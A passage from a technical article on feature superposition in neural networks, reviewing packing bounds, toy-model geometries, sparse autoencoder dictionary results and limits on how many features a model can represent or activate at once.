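| Hänni and colleagues, one layer | all pairs of m features | √m, apart from logarithms | a fixed number | small reading errors |
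| Hänni and colleagues, deep network | circuits with m gates per layer | m^(2/3)k², apart from logarithms | at most k | a negligible share of inputs |

For two active features, the upper and lower bounds are close. With more active features, the constructions quickly become too large to be useful. With a million features and 37 of them active, m^(2/3)k² is about 14 million neurons. Neither paper establishes whether a network of width 4,096 could compute with that many active features.

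A September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, likewise reports that the required width depends on how the inputs are encoded, how sparse they are and whether the outputs have to serve as inputs to another layer. The difference between exact and approximate readings doesn't by itself explain why the published bounds differ.

Evidence that training finds such constructions comes from small networks. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks by ordinary gradient descent in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, and Adler and Shavit report that output channels appeared in them. Another network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that its training targets unintentionally mixed the inputs, and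 that its advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains a network to minimize the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors especially heavily. The network learns all 100 functions about equally well, probably by sharing neurons among them.

Li and colleagues point out that in such experiments, a layer with a tiny average error can still fail on most inputs. For instance, a layer with a million outputs could get one output wrong on every input and still have an error rate of one in a million.

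### Directions from a rule

A network could avoid storing a list of directions by generating them from a rule. The BCH construction described earlier gives 69 billion directions in 4,096 dimensions, each specified by three field elements, or 36 bits. A short program can calculate any coordinate as needed. This is consistent with the counting argument because the rule is a single function with a short description.

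A network can also build directions from parts. Suppose it stores 100,000 random sign vectors for one kind of property and 100,000 for another, all in 4,096 dimensions, which takes 819 million numbers. Multiplying one vector of each kind coordinate by coordinate (and rescaling to length 1) gives 10¹⁰ combined directions. Two combinations that share a part are as close to perpendicular as their other parts are, because the shared signs cancel. The coherence of the whole set is probably below about 0.15, much like that of 10¹⁰ independent random vectors. Adding the two vectors would be simpler for a network, but two sums that share a part have a cosine of about ½.

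Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable. To read the AND of features A and B, we add the outputs of the neurons where the weights of A and B have the same sign and subtract the outputs of the others. If B is inactive, its weights don't affect the outputs, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If both are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so those neurons have larger outputs on average after the ReLU. A million features have 5 × 10¹¹ pairwise ANDs, and the layer stores nothing about any particular one.

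Whether these directions count as separate features depends on what the network can do with them. If its response to "red square" is always its response to "red" plus its response to "square", it is using two features, even if the combination has its own direction. To respond separately to each combination, it needs information about each one. Matching each of 10¹⁰ features to its own output, in any order we choose, takes about 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits, or 20 billion 16-bit parameters. This is far less than an explicit list of the directions requires, but almost three times what the 7-billion-parameter models have. Storing one arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each feature takes only 625 million parameters, so the number of parameters alone doesn't rule that out.

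By this standard, a readable direction isn't enough to show that the network uses a feature. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result for random weights could explain why probes can find arbitrary XORs in language models. The XOR of two features A and B is active when exactly one of them is, and it equals A + B − 2(A AND B). A layer that makes A, B and their AND linearly readable therefore makes the XOR readable too, even if no later layer uses it.

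## What trained models show

Small networks trained on sparse features store more features than they have dimensions. But in the best-known experiments, the features formed regular arrangements with fewer than three features per dimension, at angles far from 90°. The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows in advance what their features are, and the usual method of finding them requires the researcher to choose how many to look for.

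### Regular shapes in small networks

Elhage and colleagues generated artificial features, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Their network multiplies the list of N strengths, x, by a matrix W to get n numbers. It then estimates the strengths as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a list of biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is therefore both the direction and the probe of feature i. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors, weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned to each feature.

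Without the ReLU, the best such network gives the n most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, it again stored two at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. As features become rarer, a larger share of the non-zero inputs have only one active feature. The ReLU removes negative interference on those inputs, as in the earlier example in the plane, and a negative bias also removes small positive interference.

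In another experiment, 400 equally important features shared 30 dimensions. To measure feature i's share, Elhage and colleagues divided |Wᵢ|² by the sum of (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself, where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For three unit vectors spaced 120° apart, this gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or 2/3 of a dimension each. As they varied the sparsity, the values clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes.

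| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Largest absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.81 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face turned by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | about 0.8 |

Groups like these occupy perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only within their own group. Ten square antiprisms, for example, would fit 80 features into 30 dimensions. The number of features therefore grows in proportion to n, and Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored. They demonstrated superposition, but not the exponentially large sets of almost perpendicular directions that they cited to make it plausible. They also warned that the shapes might be specific to their toy model.

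### Which features get a direction

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, with 50 active on average. All the features were equally frequent and important, yet narrow networks stored some of them and shrank the vectors of the others almost to zero. The number stored was always larger than n and grew with the width until, above a critical width, every feature had a direction.

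We can estimate this width by comparing the error from ignoring a feature with the error from storing it. Ignoring a feature adds an error equal to its average squared strength. This is about 4k/(3N) at any width, because the feature is active with probability k/N and its strength is then uniform between 0 and 2. Storing the feature adds error through interference, which Guo and colleagues estimate at about (2k²/(3nN)) ln(N/k) for wide networks. This error decreases as n grows. The two errors are of similar size when n is proportional to k ln(N/k), and the critical width in the experiments grew at this rate.

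Compressed sensing needs the same number of dimensions, up to a constant factor. For N = 1,000,000 features with k = 37 active at once, k ln(N/k) is about 380. The critical width depends mainly on k, because N affects it only through the logarithm. In this model, interference prevents the network from storing more features before the space runs out of almost perpendicular directions. If some features are rarer than others, the network drops the rarest first and needs a greater width to store them all.

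### Overlaps and width in language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore used a similar toy model to study why larger language models make better predictions. They gave 10,240 features unequal frequencies, with one active on average, and trained networks of 8 to 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a term in the training algorithm that normally shrinks the weights. With ordinary weight decay, the networks stored only the most frequent features, and the error depended on the total frequency of the missing ones. When they reversed the term so that it pushed each feature's vector toward length 1, the networks stored every feature, and the error fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions. For three very different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents of 1/n were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

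The explanation is that when one feature is active, the squared error in reading another is about the squared cosine between their directions, which averages about 1/n. In a set of smaller networks, Liu and colleagues found that about n²/2 of the most frequent features had an average squared cosine close to the Welch bound. When all features were about equally frequent, their absolute cosines also varied less than those of random directions. Training therefore arranged these features better than random choice would, but the rarer features overlapped more.

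Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the token's row in the model's final matrix as its direction. The mean squared cosine between rows decreased roughly like 1/n, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. The models' prediction loss on four collections of text fits a constant plus a term proportional to 1/n^(0.91 ± 0.04).

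The trend in the cosines is weak evidence about how well training packs directions, because random directions follow it too. The values can also be far from 1/n even when their trend is proportional to 1/n. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its predictions, so Luisto's average cosine of 0.27 for GPT-2 small implies a mean squared cosine of at least 0.073, which is 56 times 1/n for the model's 768 dimensions.

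Tokens are also a poor substitute for features, because a model needs a row for every token it can predict, however it represents more abstract properties. And a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens doesn't require exponential packing, since the block construction described earlier fits 295,680 directions into 768 dimensions within 3.6° of perpendicular. The loss exponent can't be attributed to width alone, because wider models in these families usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues discuss this and expect depth to contribute about as much as width.

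*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates a model's tolerance from its token embeddings, as the average cosine between them plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.0645. Guha then applies a formula fitted to optimized sets of at most 32,000 vectors and obtains an upper limit of about 40 million directions. This is not a true upper limit, because the Delsarte–Goethals set described earlier has 3.5 × 10¹³ directions in 4,096 dimensions, almost 900,000 times as many, with no cosine above 0.0625. The tolerance is also questionable, because the same estimate for random directions is 2/√n, or 0.031 here, however many directions there are. Guha cautions that the absolute capacities are unreliable and that features may not have the same geometry as embeddings.

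### What a dictionary's size tells us

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features directly. They choose the number of directions in the dictionary, and either fix how many can be active at once or set a penalty that affects how many are active.

In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 directions active per token on average. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million directions on GPT-4 the same year. Researchers chose these sizes within the limits of what they could train, so the sizes don't measure how many features either model has.

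Anthropic extracted millions of features from a model with far fewer dimensions, so the features can't all be exactly perpendicular. Guha concludes that they must be nearly orthogonal, but that doesn't follow. The construction with a shared component in the section on reading features can have any number of directions within about 26° of one another, and probes can still tell them apart.

A dictionary can also contain mixtures of features instead of the features themselves. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains this with a family of three features: "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has room for only one direction, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of the other two. With two directions, the best choices are "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no direction is active for all pets. The dictionary needs three directions to represent the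 features separately. If the three original directions are perpendicular and equally long, the two mixtures have a cosine of ½, so a researcher who measured it would find an overlap that the underlying features don't have.

Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in dictionaries for Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. In a dictionary of 512 directions, one direction for words beginning with "a" responded to at least 88% of the words in each of the groups beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 directions, the best match for "a" still responded to all the "ah" words but to only 24% to 39% of each other group, and separate directions for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 directions, there was again a general "a" direction, which responded to at least 93% of each group, alongside separate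 directions for the two-letter beginnings.

Researchers had previously seen broad features split into narrower ones as dictionaries grew, and this result suggests that the broad features can come back. But the temporary loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active directions as the largest one, so the number of active directions allowed, rather than dictionary size, may have caused the splitting.

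The measured angles also depend on the dictionary. For 22 directions associated with words beginning with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 with a dictionary of 32,768 directions and 0.008 with one of 131,072. Random cosines in 3,072 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.018, so the first median is eight standard deviations and the second is less than half of one. In Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio were likewise near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that such directions share a component for San Francisco, and that a dictionary allowing more active features would separate it out.

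The comparison covers one small family of features in one model, and the larger dictionary also used 128 active directions instead of 64. The packing bounds concern the largest cosine, which a median doesn't limit. But the comparison does show that the same model's features can appear clustered or nearly perpendicular depending on the researcher's settings.

### When the number of features is well defined

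Peng and colleagues propose two conditions under which a model would have a definite number of features, which they call atomic. The first is that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, with strengths that are zero or positive. The second is that no combination of up to 2K of the directions comes close to canceling out, so two different lists of strengths can't produce nearly the same vector.

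They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary satisfying the same condition can reproduce the activations with fewer than K active directions. M is also the smallest number of directions that can reproduce every activation with fewer than 2K active at a time. This definition of M doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of dictionary size.

The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. No finite collection of texts can satisfy this exactly for K above 1, because the strengths on any one text lie on a single line through the origin. The theorem also applies only to exact reproduction, and real dictionaries leave some error.

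Features that imply other features cause a further difficulty. Every text about dogs is also about animals. If "animal" has direction a₁ and strength z₁, and "dog" has direction a₂ and strength z₂, then for any λ of at least zero,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

The right-hand side describes the same activations with a different "dog" direction and a different "animal" strength, and each feature is still active on the same texts. If the unit vectors a₁ and a₂ have a positive cosine, setting λ equal to that cosine makes the new "dog" direction perpendicular to "animal". The activations alone therefore don't determine the angle between a feature and a more specific one that implies it, so the coherence of the features may not be well defined even when their number is.

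A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Under suitable assumptions, a good enough dictionary of size m recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features after the m most frequent. If the i-th most frequent feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the theorem guarantees recovery of on the order of m^(1 − 1/α) features. For α = 2 and m = 131,072, that is about 360 times an unknown constant. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the guarantee almost disappears. Liu and colleagues measured values of α close to 1 for tokens, though features might be distributed differently. Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

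One test of the theory used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, trained on embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2 and from Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. If small dictionaries recover the most frequent features, larger ones should find those features again. About 73% of the directions in the Gemini dictionaries of size 4,096, and 69% in the Nemotron ones, had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most.

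A match here means a cosine of at least 0.7. That is far too high to occur by chance in thousands of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of 45° and leaves about half of each vector's squared length unexplained by the other, so a feature could also match a mixture that contains it. Peng and colleagues found only about 11,000 features in common between the two models' largest dictionaries (8% of each dictionary) when they required an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 when they required 0.5.

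These results are good evidence that dictionaries recover some stable structure. They don't give an estimate of M, because larger dictionaries kept yielding more features up to the largest size tested. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, and say residual streams would be a natural next step.

### Correlated features

The packing bounds treat all pairs of directions alike, but interference matters more between features that are often active together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, two features that were always active together tended to get perpendicular directions, since any interference between them would have occurred whenever either was active. When a network represented two sets of ten such features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the sets. Features that were never active together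 often got opposite directions.

When three pairs of correlated features had to share two dimensions, perpendicular directions were impossible, and the network placed the two features in each pair side by side. If the features were active often enough, it merged each pair into a single direction. The number of features such a network stores therefore depends on which ones occur together, even when n, N and the frequency of each feature are fixed.

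*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured how much correlations in the inputs determine the arrangement by training ten networks in each setting and comparing the cosines between the same pairs of classes across networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosines from two training runs had an average correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when correlations extended across all the classes. Which classes end up close together is therefore mostly an accident of training in the first case but largely determined by the data in the second, where a random packing is a poor model of the result.

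Overlap between related features can even be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks that can reconstruct a feature better when correlated features are also active than when it occurs alone, as in the earlier example of "Christmas" and "December". This explains why features with related meanings form clusters. The paper also finds that the same network can use helpful interference and remove harmful interference with a ReLU.

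This explanation of clusters differs from the one Peng and colleagues give. If clusters come from mixtures in a small dictionary, they should disappear as the dictionary grows and allows more active features, but they should remain if the network itself places related features close together. The result for words beginning with "a" supports the mixture explanation for that family, but both could be right for different features.

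### Features that need more than one direction

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found that features for the months of the year are arranged in a cycle that matches the calendar. If twelve unit vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, neighboring ones are 30° apart and have a cosine of 0.87. This exceeds any small tolerance for near-orthogonality, but the arrangement is useful because it represents which months are close in the year.

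It is also unclear how many features this is. We could count twelve, one for each month, or a single two-dimensional feature whose value is a position on the circle. We could also count four, because two perpendicular directions and their opposites can produce every point in the plane with at most two non-negative strengths. All three descriptions fit the same activations. Peng and colleagues favor descriptions that use separate directions, and show that small sets of dictionary features can reproduce curved arrangements of dates and colors. They point out that such curves can arise from correlated strengths even when the directions are unrelated.

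*Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that a list of separate directions can leave out how features relate. In one example, features for the three moves of a hand game overlap with one another, and so do features for the two sides of a coin, but the two groups don't overlap. Standard methods return five separate vectors, without the grouping. The paper instead uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from all the directions to identify which perpendicular subspaces each feature occupies. Packing would then require low interference between groups, with no limit on cosines inside a group.

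### Which limit is closest

Nemotron's width of 4,096 is one for which we have detailed bounds. Its largest dictionary has 131,072 directions, or 32 per dimension. A Kerdock set has 64 times as many, all within 0.9° of perpendicular, and even 131,072 random directions would have a coherence of only about 0.1. Geometry would not be an obstacle for a much larger dictionary either. If we placed 34 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.12. (Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so we can't make the comparison for its actual dictionary.)

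The number of parameters is a more serious constraint. Storing Nemotron's 131,072 directions takes 537 million numbers, about 7% of the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model. Storing 34 million directions would take 137 billion numbers, about 17 times that model's parameter count. A model could avoid storing its directions by generating them from a rule, but the earlier limit of about 12 million freely assigned features for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would still apply.

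The limit on how many features can be active at once is the closest to being reached. Nemotron's largest dictionary uses 128 features at a time. The next table applies the formulas for random directions and most combinations of active features to 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Method of reading | Features that can be active |
|---|---|
| Threshold at ½ | 43 |
| Best common threshold | 68 |
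| ℓ₁ minimization, no noise | about 340 |

The dictionary therefore uses two to three times as many active features as a simple threshold could identify reliably, but fewer than joint recovery could handle. This doesn't show that the model has reached its limit, because the threshold formulas assume features of equal strength and require every reading to be correct, whereas a dictionary may contain many weak features and tolerate errors. Peng and colleagues also chose the number 128, and the dictionary would have used 64 if they had chosen that instead.

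Identifying 300 active features out of the 34 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary with a threshold at ½ would take about 42,000 dimensions. To tell whether a real model is near this limit, researchers would need to measure how many of its features are active at once in a way that doesn't depend on the sparsity they chose for the autoencoder.
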